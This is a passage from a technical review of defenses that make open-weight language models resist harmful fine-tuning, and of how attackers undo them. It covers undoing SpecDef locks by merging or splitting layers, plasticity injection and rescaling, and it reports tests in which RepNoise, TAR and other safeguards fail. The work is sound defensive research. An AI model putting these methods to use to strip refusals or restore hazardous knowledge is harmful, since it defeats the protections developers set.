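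The same mechanism would make L2 Init a poor way to repair a pretrained model. A weight that the current task doesn't use drifts back toward its random starting value. Under plain gradient descent, with the learning rate and $\lambda$ both at 0.01, it moves halfway back in about 3,500 steps. This drift frees up capacity in a network that only has to learn the next task, and forgetting is explicitly outside the study's scope. In a language model, the drift would gradually erase any knowledge that training on the attacker's data does not use.

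The attacker would also need to know $\theta_0$, which developers often don't publish. Drawing new random values at every step is a poor substitute, since it did much worse than L2 Init in the three sequences where Kumar and colleagues tried it. Using the released weights as $\theta_0$ would pull the model back toward its locked state. The penalty proposed by Lewandowski and colleagues partly avoids the need for $\theta_0$, because it keeps only the overall distribution of the weights close to the starting distribution, which an attacker might be able to guess from the model's design. It reached lower error in fewer steps than other penalties, but it too would change weights that a finished model relies on.

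*Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (2024) proposes keeping the largest singular value of each layer close to 1, where it typically starts. A simple penalty of this kind is

$$\big(\sigma_1(W)-1\big)^2$$

If a layer stretches its input by 5 in one direction and by 1 in another, this penalty reduces only the 5. The paper reports better results than other methods on image tasks, with less need to tune the settings. But a pretrained layer may need to stretch one direction strongly, so reducing that stretch would change the model's outputs unless another layer compensated. In a model locked with SpecDef, the enlarged singular values and the inserted layers cancel out, so shrinking either alone would damage the model.

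### Normalization and activation functions

Layer normalization keeps the inputs to activation functions in a useful range. For each input to the network, it subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the layer's preactivations and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$\hat z_i = \frac{z_i-\mu}{s}$$

If three ReLU units have preactivations of −12, −10 and −8, all three output zero. After normalization the values are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the third unit is active again.

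Lyle and colleagues combined layer normalization with a small penalty on large weights. They tested the combination on three types of network, using sequences of 20 image tasks in which the pictures or labels changed, and accuracy tended to rise from one task to the next. Normalization alone seems less reliable. It prevented only part of the plasticity loss in tests by Kumar and colleagues. In the scrambled-digit experiment, a related method called online normalization helped at first but eventually did worse than ordinary training.

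This remedy is of little use to an attacker because most language models already contain normalization layers. Inserting more would change what the model computes. In the example, the third unit would start producing outputs that later layers were never trained to use.

A change of activation function can be gentler. AdaLin, a method that Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection*, developed, adds a linear part to each unit's activation function $\phi$:

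$$f_i(x)=\phi(x)+\alpha_i\,x\,g(x), \qquad g(x)=\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{|\phi'(x)|}{M}\right)$$

The network learns a separate $\alpha_i$ for each unit, and $M$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$. $g$ is 1 where $\phi$ is flat, so the linear part lets gradients through, and 0 where $\phi$ is steepest, so the linear part disappears. With ReLU, the result is $x$ for positive inputs and $\alpha_i x$ for negative ones, which is an older design called PReLU.

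In one test, networks were trained to memorize 250 successive sets of random labels for digit images. Ordinary ReLU networks lost much of their plasticity, while networks with AdaLin kept learning well. On tasks where earlier learning was useful, AdaLin networks beat networks trained from scratch on each task.

Razavi Rohani and colleagues used AdaLin from the start of training, with random values of $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. An attacker could instead add it to a finished model and set every $\alpha_i$ to zero, which would leave the model's outputs unchanged. In the example of the single silent unit, one training step at a learning rate of 0.1 would move $\alpha$ from 0 to −0.2 and the output from 0 to 0.4. After that, the other two weights would receive gradients too. So an attacker could probably revive silent units without resetting them.

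### Adding fresh parameters

An attacker can also leave the old weights alone and train new ones. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, froze the last layers of a network, called the head, and added two identical copies of a new, random head. One copy learns, while the other stays frozen and the network subtracts its output:

$$h_{\theta}(x)+h_{\theta'_1}(x)-h_{\theta'_2}(x)$$

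Here $\theta$ is the old head's weights, $\theta'_1$ those of the copy that learns and $\theta'_2$ those of the frozen copy. At first the two copies' outputs cancel, so the network's predictions don't change. As the first copy learns, it adds a correction to the old head's output.

The researchers trained agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each and applied the method once, after 50 million. The head was the last two of the network's five layers. The overall score was 20 percent higher than with other methods for restoring plasticity during training. In Phoenix, where the ordinary agent had stopped improving, the method doubled the final score. It made no difference in Assault, apparently because the agent had to discover a new action to progress, which extra plasticity did not help it do.

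This is direct evidence that repairs made after the damage can work, but they don't always. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports little effect from adding a new last layer a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through training. The method was also ineffective in a set of simulated robot tasks.

Nikishin and colleagues point out that LoRA is similar to plasticity injection because it also trains a small addition to frozen weights. Attackers therefore already have a convenient form of plasticity injection.

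The two-weight model from the introduction shows how new parameters can bypass a lock. The model computes $uvx$, with $u=100$ and $v=0.01$, and the attacker wants to raise the product from 1 to 2. Suppose the attacker freezes both weights and adds a third, $s$, that starts at zero:

$$y=(uv+s)\,x$$

For an input of 1, the gradient for $s$ is the error in the output, regardless of the sizes of $u$ and $v$. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the error, and the output reaches 1.99 after 44 steps. The model does everything it did before, and the lock has no effect on training.

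The position of the new weight matters. If the attacker adds $s$ to $v$, the output is $u(v+s)x$, so the gradient passes through $u$ and becomes 100 times larger. The curvature for $s$ is then 10,000, and training at a rate of 0.1 is as unstable as before. If $u$ were zero, $s$ would receive no gradient. New parameters help only if they come after the locked part or sit beside it, or if usable gradients can still pass back through it.

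Many language models add the output of each block to its input, which gives gradients a route around a damaged block. This should make new parameters easier to train, but LoRA runs still collapsed under a strong SpecDef lock.

### Which repairs keep the model's knowledge

The table compares the methods from an attacker's point of view. "Measured" means that an experiment on ordinary networks supports the answer, and "by design" means that the answer follows from the method's formula. None of these experiments applied a continual-learning method to a locked model.

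| Method | Main cause it repairs | Works after the damage? | Keeps existing knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting dormant units (ReDo) | Dormant units (measured) | Probably (inferred) | Yes, if the units are silent on all relevant inputs (by design) |
| Continual backpropagation | Dormant units, large weights and redundant features (measured) | Probably (inferred) | Partly, as it may replace useful units (inferred) |
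| Shrink and perturb | Large weights and dormant units (measured) | Yes, in image networks (measured) | Mostly after mild shrinking (measured), less after strong noise (inferred) |
| Weight decay | Large weights (measured) | Too slow for a short attack (inferred) | Mostly, because it changes little in a short attack (inferred) |
| Pull toward initial weights (L2 Init) | Large weights and redundant features (measured) | Slowly, if the attacker knows the initial weights (inferred) | No, unused knowledge fades (inferred) |
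| Layer normalization | Shifted inputs to activation functions (measured) | Possibly (inferred) | Not fully, as inserting it changes the outputs (inferred) |
| Spectral regularization | Large singular values (measured) | Possibly (inferred) | Only if other layers compensate (inferred) |
| Plasticity injection | Any damage confined to the bypassed layers (inferred) | Yes in some games (measured), but not in every setting (measured) | Yes, until further training changes it (by design) |
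| AdaLin | Inactive or saturated units (measured) | Probably (inferred) | Yes, if the linear part starts at zero (by design) |

The effort needed to restore plasticity depends mainly on whether the damaged weights also store knowledge. An attacker can reset a unit that contributes nothing with almost no effort. But if the weights that store the model's knowledge of chemistry have become hard to train, resetting them to random values erases that knowledge too, and the attacker then has to find chemistry data and teach it to the model again.

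A lock should therefore make the useful weights hard to train. Accidental plasticity loss suggests no obvious way to do this, because the damage that is easiest to add without changing a model's outputs is also easy to remove. Even a lock on useful weights would fail if the attacker could get the desired behavior by training new parameters on top of the old features. New parameters may be enough to remove refusals, since the model already has the knowledge. Teaching the model an unfamiliar subject is more likely to require changing the features, so the lock has a better chance of slowing this kind of fine-tuning.

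Randomizing working weights may also do less damage if the attacker knows which ones to choose. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) delayed the examples that small language models needed to learn a particular skill. When the examples came too late, the models never learned it. Randomizing only the query and key weights in the attention heads made the skill learnable again in all six runs, while randomizing the value weights, which determine what information attention passes on, helped in none. The query and key weights probably support other skills too, so randomizing them may damage those skills, but it leaves most of the model unchanged.

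There is also an upper limit to the compute an attacker needs. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions earlier work that reset an entire network and then trained it to imitate the version from before the reset. Doing the same with a locked model would restore both plasticity and knowledge, but it is a form of distillation and can take about as much compute as pretraining.

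### How to test the remedies against a lock

In a first experiment, researchers could train a small network to recognize the handwritten digits 0 to 7, then lock several copies of it in different ways. They might add silent units to one copy, rescale the layers of another, and train a third on thousands of rounds of random labels before retraining it on the original digits. They would then apply each remedy to every locked copy and train the copies to recognize 8 and 9.

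The researchers would measure accuracy on the first eight digits right after applying each remedy, to see how much knowledge it destroyed. They would then count the training steps the network needed to recognize 8 and 9 reliably. They would also have to test the remedies on an unlocked copy, because otherwise they could mistake a remedy that speeds up learning in any network for one that breaks the lock.

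The experiment should include a second task that requires little new learning, such as giving the digits 0 to 7 different labels. This task is closer to removing refusals, because the network can already tell the digits apart and only has to respond differently. A lock that made it slower to learn 8 and 9 but not to relabel the other digits would do little to protect a model's refusals.

The remaining protection could then be expressed as a locking factor that includes the cost of repair:

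$$\kappa_{\text{repaired}}=\min_r\frac{C_{\text{repair}}(r)+C_{\text{train}}(r)}{C_{\text{unlocked}}}$$

Here $r$ ranges over the remedies, the numerator is the computation needed to repair and then train the locked network, and $C_{\text{unlocked}}$ is the computation needed to train the original. Suppose a lock lengthens a 30-step attack to 3,000 steps, but resetting dormant units takes as much computation as 10 steps and brings the attack back to 30. The locking factor then falls from 100 to (10 + 30)/30, or about 1.3.

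The test should also let both sides adapt. The developer could design a lock to resist the known remedies, for example by adding the misleading constant unit described above, and the attacker could then study the lock and combine remedies. If a lock survived this in small networks, researchers could repeat the test on a language model they had pretrained themselves. They would then know what data it had learned from and could measure which knowledge each repair destroyed.

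## Undoing a lock by rewriting the same function

Some of the repairs in the previous section, such as resetting a silent unit or adding two new heads that cancel each other out, rewrite a model without changing its outputs. If a developer can slow learning by choosing different weights for the same function, an attacker may be able to switch to weights that learn faster. Rosati and colleagues prove that this works against a broad class of locks, including their own method, SpecDef. The rewrite in their proof makes the model several times larger, but an attacker can undo the simplest locks with one matrix multiplication per layer.

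### Equivalent weights that learn at different speeds

Researchers have used such rewrites to speed up ordinary training. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that moves the weights in one large jump to a point with the same loss where the next training steps make faster progress. The method sped up gradient descent on several regression problems and on recognizing handwritten digits.

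A loss with two weights shows why this can help:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+100y^2)$$

The loss is 50 both at $x=10$, $y=0$ and at $x=0$, $y=1$. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step from the second point, but needs about 460 steps to get 99 percent of the way there from the first. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) explains that the method searches for the equivalent weights with the largest gradient. Here, that means jumping from the first point to the second, where the gradient is 100 instead of 10. *ARO* (2026) also notes that gradients and updates can differ dramatically between weights with the same loss.

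A lock moves the model to weights from which it learns slowly. But the developer does this only once, before release, and an attacker can move the weights again afterwards. Lower curvature would be more useful to the attacker than a larger gradient, since a model locked with SpecDef already has very large gradients in some directions.

### Why only the weights can raise curvature without limit

Rosati and colleagues begin by asking which parts of a network a developer could use to raise the curvature as far as they like. Their theorem covers a network of weight matrices separated by activation functions, and it makes three assumptions:

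- The inputs have a maximum size $c$. This is a mild assumption, because image models scale pixel values to a fixed range, language models take their inputs from a finite table, and every training set has a largest example.
- The activation function $\phi$ does not stretch distances by much, so its slope is never far above 1.
- The slope of $\phi$ does not change too abruptly, so its second derivative is never far above 1 either.

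Under these assumptions, only a change to the weight matrices can raise the largest singular value of the Hessian without limit while preserving the outputs. The proof works by elimination. For a network with two weights and output $f=w_2\,\phi(w_1x)$, two entries of the Hessian are

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_2\,\partial w_1}=\phi'(w_1x)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_1^2}=w_2\,\phi''(w_1x)\,x^2$$

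The input contributes at most $c$ to the first expression and $c^2$ to the second, and the derivatives of $\phi$ contribute at most about 1, so only $w_2$ can grow without limit. In larger networks the entries become products of matrices, but the same reasoning applies.

Real language models also contain attention and normalization. Rosati and colleagues argue that the theorem covers these parts too, provided that normalization never divides by a number too close to zero. They expect any counterexample to need a very unusual architecture. A developer could, for instance, use an activation function 1,000 times as steep as normal. But $\phi(1{,}000z)$ is the same as an ordinary $\phi$ applied after weights 1,000 times as large, so an attacker could convert the steep activation back into a lock on the weights.

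The theorem only rules out unlimited control. A lock needs just enough curvature to make training impractical, and the theorem doesn't show that inputs and activation functions can't supply that much. It also doesn't cover locks that slow training in other ways.

### Splitting large matrices into smaller ones

The other theorem gives the attacker a way to reduce the largest singular values. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with $n$ layers. By adding at most

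$$(k-1)\,n$$

linear layers, an attacker can reduce this value to $M^{1/k}$ without changing any output.

To see why, take one matrix whose largest singular value is $\sigma$ and write it as a product of two. If one factor has a largest value of $r$, the other needs at least $\sigma/r$. The larger of these is as small as possible when they are equal, at $r=\sqrt{\sigma}$. For a square matrix, the singular value decomposition gives such a split directly:

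$$W=U\Sigma V^\top=\big(U\Sigma^{1/2}U^\top\big)\big(U\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top\big)$$

With $k$ factors, each has a largest value of $\sigma^{1/k}$. Two factors reduce a value of one million to 1,000, three reduce it to 100, and six reduce it to 10. To bring $M$ down to a level $r$ at which training works, the attacker needs about

$$k=\frac{\log M}{\log r}$$

factors per layer. The developer can therefore raise $M$ from a million to a trillion and only double the number of factors.

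Smaller singular values do not always mean lower curvature. In the simplest version of SpecDef, the output is $cbx$ with $b=\alpha$ and $c=1/\alpha$, and its sensitivity to $c$ is $\alpha x$. Splitting $b$ into two factors of $\sqrt{\alpha}$ lowers the largest weight, but the output stays just as sensitive to $c$. The attacker also has to split $c$ into two factors of $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, which lowers the sensitivity to each factor to $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x$. The theorem's budget allows for this if $n$ includes the layers that the lock added.

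### What splitting cost in tests

Rosati and colleagues tested splitting by repeating their relearning attack on Llama-3.1-8B, with one locked layer and a learning rate of 0.00003. The table shows how many steps each run lasted. Every run that did not collapse reached about 60 percent accuracy on the biology questions.

| Layers added by the attacker | No lock | Multiplier 100,000 | Multiplier 1 million | Multiplier 1 billion |
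|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10, collapsed | 10, collapsed | 10, collapsed |
| 1 | 80 | 130 | 10, collapsed | 10, collapsed |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | 100 | 10, collapsed |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

These results fit the theorem well. Training succeeded whenever the root of the multiplier was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. Three added layers were enough to overcome a multiplier of a billion.

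Locking every layer made the attack more expensive. The researchers tried this on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters and a safeguard that makes it return nothing when a request is harmful. Without a lock, ten steps of fine-tuning removed the safeguard. SpecDef increased the model to 876 million parameters, and to undo the lock the attacker had to enlarge it further:

| Multiplier | Size needed, compared with the locked model |
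|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

For the strongest lock, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The exact increase in model size is uncertain. Rosati and colleagues give a total of 4.99 billion parameters, only 5.7 times the size of the locked model, but this total leaves out some layers.

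The size rose from 4 times to 10 times, faster than the logarithm in the theorem would suggest. If the attacker had only needed to reduce every singular value to the same level each time, the size would have risen to about 5.6 times. Rosati and colleagues explain that moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together, so a fully locked model needs smaller values in each layer than a model with one locked layer.

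Even so, making the lock 100 times stronger made the attacker's model only 2.5 times larger. At 7.5 seconds per step, an attack of 500 steps on SmolLM2 would take about an hour. The extra computation would be a bigger obstacle with larger models. If the same ratios held for a model with 70 billion parameters, SpecDef would roughly double the model's size and the attacker would have to train about 1.4 trillion parameters, which few attackers could afford.

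### Why simple locks cost almost nothing to undo

The theorem gives an amount of computation that is enough to undo a lock, but another method may need less, and for SpecDef there is an obvious one that does. No activation function separates the enlarged matrix from the layer that compensates for it, so an attacker can multiply the two together and get the original matrix back. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 137 billion operations, or less than a thousandth of a second on a processor that performs 200 trillion per second. It also makes the model smaller, whereas splitting makes it larger. Rosati and colleagues concede that an attacker can combine the layers this way. Elsewhere they call attacks that need less computation than splitting unlikely, but the alternatives they consider there are shrinking the large layers and rounding or clipping the weights, which make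 training unstable or ruin the model.

Sakamoto and colleagues reach the same conclusion about rescaling in general. They study a model that multiplies two matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, to match a target. If the developer divides $W_1$ by $a$ and multiplies $W_2$ by $a$, the condition number of the Hessian is at least

$$a^4\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2(W_2)}{\sigma_{\min}^2(W_1)}$$

With $a=100$, this lower limit is 100 million times higher than before. Yet an attacker can find the imbalance by comparing the sizes of the two matrices and reverse it with one multiplication and one division, so the damage to training doesn't measure how hard the lock is to remove.

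If a developer found a way to hide the compensation, for example by spreading it across the network so that no two matrices obviously belong together, an attacker could still split every matrix with a large singular value without knowing how it got that way. Rosati and colleagues did not try to hide their lock because they expected splitting to defeat a hidden version too. Hiding the lock could therefore increase the attacker's work from almost nothing to the work of splitting the matrices, but probably no further.

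### Optimizers that correct for curvature

An attacker might also leave the weights as they are and use an optimizer that adjusts to curvature. Rosati and colleagues tested three on the same biology task. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon makes all the singular values of each matrix's update the same size, so no single direction dominates.

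The researchers ran each optimizer three times at each of three learning rates. The table shows the average number of steps at the fastest rate for the unlocked model and what happened as they strengthened the lock.

| Optimizer | No lock | Multiplier 1,000 | Multiplier 10,000 | Multiplier 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 316 | 140, none collapsed | At least 7 of 9 collapsed | All collapsed |
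| Sophia | 36 | All collapsed | Not reported | Not reported |
| AdaHessian | 60 | At least 7 of 9 collapsed | All collapsed | Not reported |

None of them defeated a strong lock, although Muon trained the weakly locked model faster than the unlocked one.

Part of the explanation is where SpecDef puts the curvature. Sophia and AdaHessian look only at the diagonal of the Hessian, which holds the curvature for each weight on its own. SpecDef mostly raises the entries off the diagonal, which describe how changes in two weights interact. Take this small Hessian:

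$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1{,}000\\1{,}000&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its diagonal suggests a curvature of 1, but its largest singular value is 1,001. An optimizer that set its step size from the diagonal would take steps that are far too long.

Newton's method uses the whole Hessian, but it has a different weakness. It assumes that the curvature stays roughly constant over each step. The relevant quantity is a limit $L_2$ on how fast the Hessian changes:

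$$\lVert\nabla^2\ell(\theta)-\nabla^2\ell(\theta')\rVert\le L_2\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

If $\mu$ is the lowest curvature at the solution, the usual guarantee of fast convergence applies only within a distance of

$$\frac{2\mu}{3L_2}$$

A lock that increases $L_2$ by a factor of 1,000 narrows this region by the same factor. Rosati and colleagues show that large singular values can raise both $L_2$ and ordinary curvature.

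They also tested several such methods on the tiny network that separates two spirals, choosing the best settings for each method before and after locking. After locking, accuracy fell from 84 to 62 percent with KFAC, which approximates curvature in blocks, and from 75 to 64 percent with a variant of Newton's method. Standard Newton's method scored about 62 percent both times, so this result is weak evidence about the lock's effect.

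This evidence is limited because the researchers tried only a few learning rates on the language model, and lower ones might have worked better on locked models. A weaker guarantee for Newton's method also doesn't prove that it must be slow. But an attacker who can merge the layers does not need a special optimizer.

### A guarantee must hold for the fastest version

In their later paper on removing information, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues turn the existence of equivalent weights into a requirement for any proof of tamper resistance. Let $T_g(\theta)$ stand for the weights after a rewrite $g$ that preserves the function, and let $t_{\text{rec}}$ be the recovery time under a particular attack. Suppose a developer promises a minimum recovery time $B$ based on some property that every equivalent version shares. Then

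$$B\le\min_g\,t_{\text{rec}}\big(T_g(\theta)\big)$$

A guarantee that a model will learn harmful tasks slowly has to hold for the fastest-learning set of weights that computes the same function. If an attacker can easily convert the released weights into that set, it doesn't matter which set the developer released. The guarantee can still be useful if every equivalent set learns slowly.

The paper applies this to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A model whose outputs carry no information about a dangerous subject can still learn it quickly. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, $a=0$ and $b=1$, the output is always zero and so carries no information about the answer, but one training step solves the task.

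The researchers built a similar case on top of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They froze the model and trained only a new part that sorted news articles by topic. At the start, its output was zero for every article. A scale factor $s$ controlled the size of the signals reaching the trainable part. With $s=1$, training typically reached 70 percent accuracy in one step. With $s=0.02$ it took 306 steps, and with $s=0.015$ it did not get there within 500. But training at scale $s$ and learning rate $\eta$ is exactly the same as training at scale 1 and learning rate

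$$\eta s^2$$

An attacker could therefore remove the whole delay at $s=0.02$ by multiplying the learning rate by 2,500. Someone who tested only one learning rate would have mistaken the delay for strong protection.

### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

The paper's largest experiment tests the query-key rescaling described earlier on the Deep Ignorance models of O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who had reported that filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data made a model resist fine-tuning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rescaled a filtered and an unfiltered model by a factor $\alpha$, which takes one pass through the query and key weights. They then trained each model on biology questions for 293 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent. Each row of the table summarizes three runs.

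| Model | $\alpha$ | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the filtered model made it learn the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had already been trained on the dangerous texts. The researchers conclude that, after accounting for the choice of weights, filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

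That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers did not rescale the unfiltered model by 8, which might have sped it up too, and by their own argument, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model. The rescaled filtered model also remained 6 points behind on new questions, although there were only 100 of them and results varied by several points between runs. All the runs used the same learning rate, and attackers usually use a different optimizer from the one tested. The experiment does show that a difference in recovery time between two models can depend heavily on arbitrary details of how their weights are stored.

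The largest speedup was in BERT-Tiny, a language model with two blocks. The researchers trained it to sort news articles into four topics, then trained it to lose the ability to tell two of them apart. Its accuracy on those two fell from 91.7 percent to about 53 percent, close to guessing. In one run, the model needed 280 steps to recover without rescaling and 25 after rescaling with $\alpha=32$.

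This comparison comes from a single run. The highest of the three learning rates tested worked best for both versions, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the gap. In a separate test, a 14-million-parameter model took between 865 and 1,825 steps to memorize 128 random associations, depending on the scale, so a twofold difference may be more typical than an elevenfold one.

### Which locks escape

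These arguments do not cover DLR-Lock. It changes the architecture and slows training mainly by making each step take longer, so the theorem about curvature doesn't apply. No simple formula turns its deep networks back into ordinary ones, so an attacker has to retrain replacements. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this takes about as much computation as creating the lock.

*Gradient Immunity* assumes a release in which a small part of the model is protected and the rest is open. If the protection held, an attacker could not merge or rescale the protected part, though this is an inference and the paper does not discuss such rewrites. An ordinary weight file offers no such protection. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking to hardware that verifies what software is running, or to encryption that lets people use a model without seeing its weights.

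Defenses that flatten the loss are also outside the theorems, but rewriting can still defeat them. In the two-weight example, gradient descent makes no progress if both weights are zero, but an attacker can change one of them to 1 without changing the output. Rosati and colleagues found something similar in language models with older defenses. After they raised the largest singular values of 20 layers tenfold, a model protected by RepNoise relearned hazardous biology in 26 steps. Before the change, it had not done so in 510 steps. The same rewrite sped up relearning in an unprotected model from 100 steps to 20. A higher learning rate had a similar effect in their other tests, so part of the original protection probably came from training with too low a learning rate.

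Rewriting also cannot give a model knowledge it never had. If a developer leaves a subject out of pretraining, every equivalent version of the model lacks the same facts, and the attacker has to find data containing them. Rescaling may then help the model learn faster from those data.

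## How long the protection lasts in tests

Most published defenses against harmful fine-tuning delay an attacker by tens or hundreds of training steps. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues know of none that lasted beyond several hundred steps when outside researchers tested it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from methods that protect refusals or suppress dangerous knowledge but leave the model able to learn, so it applies to induced loss of plasticity only by analogy. The published tests of methods that do impair learning, such as SpecDef and DLR-Lock, come from the researchers who built them.

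### What a fair test needs

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare testing a model's safeguards to rating a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model's safeguards likewise needs to state which attacks they withstand and for how long. Casper and colleagues write that the field has no standard procedure for such tests. They know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it to cause harm before release.

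An attacker can try several learning rates and several random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training examples, and keep the best result. If a single run breaks a defense with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs breaks it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A defense that survives 80 percent of runs has a 67 percent chance of failing at least once in five runs, so a developer learns more from the worst run than from the average.

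The attacker also decides, after the release, how long to train. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) borrows a check from research on attacks against image classifiers. The tester doubles the number of attack steps, and if the attack then succeeds more often, the original test was too short.

A test also needs an ordinary model that goes through the same attack for comparison. If the defended model becomes harmful after 300 fine-tuning steps and the ordinary one after 290, the defense has added almost no protection.

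Finally, the tester has to measure what the model can still do after the attack. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, describe what happens otherwise. When they searched for the attack that made Qwen3-8B most harmful, regardless of side effects, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, fell from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model will answer dangerous questions, but its answers are probably not much use. Their benchmark therefore looks for

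$$\max_a\ f(M_a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(M_a)\ge 0.9\,U(M)$$

where $M_a$ is the model after attack $a$, $f$ is its harmfulness and $U$ is its accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

### The same attacks with different seeds

Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise and TAR, two of the best-known defenses. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs gave almost the same harmfulness score as for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has no such defense. Without shuffling, they reproduced the published result.

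The developers of TAR tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. TAR failed in the same way when Qi and colleagues repeated three of those attacks with new random seeds.

Other small changes also overturned the original conclusions, including a different implementation of the training software, a different learning rate schedule and a slightly different prompt format in the final evaluation. None of these changes requires understanding how the defense works, and an attacker might make them by accident.

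### Recovery at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues compared ten older defenses in the relearning test they used for SpecDef. Each run ended when the model got 60 percent of the biology questions right or reached 510 steps. The table shows the average number of steps over three runs for eight of the ten, along with an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. ELM, RMU, NPO-SAM and GradDiff are unlearning methods, which train a model to lose selected knowledge. The last row shows one of the filtered Deep Ignorance models.

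| Defense | Accuracy before attack | Steps at rate 0.000001 | Steps at rate 0.00001 | Fewest steps at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | Over 510 | 30 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300, not all recovered | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Over 510 | 30 | 30 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | Over 510 | 43 | 43 |
| GradDiff | 23% | Over 510 | 70 | 50 |
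| TAR | 29% | Over 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining | 41% | Not tested | Over 510 | 126 |

Most of these defenses worked at the lowest learning rate, but at ten times that rate, every defense except filtering failed within 70 steps.

TAR lasted longest among the methods that developers can apply to a finished model. It lasted 66 steps, about seven times as many as the ordinary model needed, but that ratio overstates the protection because the ordinary model already got 48 percent of the questions right and had only 12 points to gain.

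A model may also sometimes reach 60 percent without having recovered the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the same set of questions. A model that trains on such questions could learn this kind of shortcut, so some of the recoveries in the table may be partly spurious.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether protection lasts if the attacker keeps training. They surveyed fifteen defenses and argue that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who moves the weights only a short distance or trains for only a few steps. With enough training, a model should leave the region where the protection applies.

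The researchers applied six of the defenses to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained every model on 9,000 harmful answers in three passes totaling 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates and measured the models at 21 points during training. A judging program called StrongREJECT scored answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful each answer would be. The researchers measured capability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

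In all 72 runs with a defense, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. In most of these runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

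The figure of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds because it counts any increase, and the smallest was 0.022. The runs differ a good deal, and the table shows four of them, all at the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Final harmfulness | Capability at release | Final capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
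| VAA on Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | At most 0.069 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

The attack on Vaccine produced a model both more harmful and more capable than the released one. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse under harmful training, but the model lost only 7 points. Qwen3-8B with VAA nearly collapsed, scoring close to the roughly 25 percent that guessing would earn on most of these questions.

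VAA on Zephyr is the real exception, because harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defense also made the model much less capable. At release, the defended Zephyr scored 24 points lower on the capability questions than the undefended one, which scored 66.4 percent. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that they tested only three passes, so they cannot tell whether VAA would have survived a longer attack.

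Each of these runs used a single seed and the same harmful dataset. The six defenses did not include RepNoise or any other defense that works by removing harmful information.

### Searching for the strongest attack

Hossain and colleagues varied the attack instead of its length. For each of 21 models and nine kinds of attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that met the capability limit. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack.

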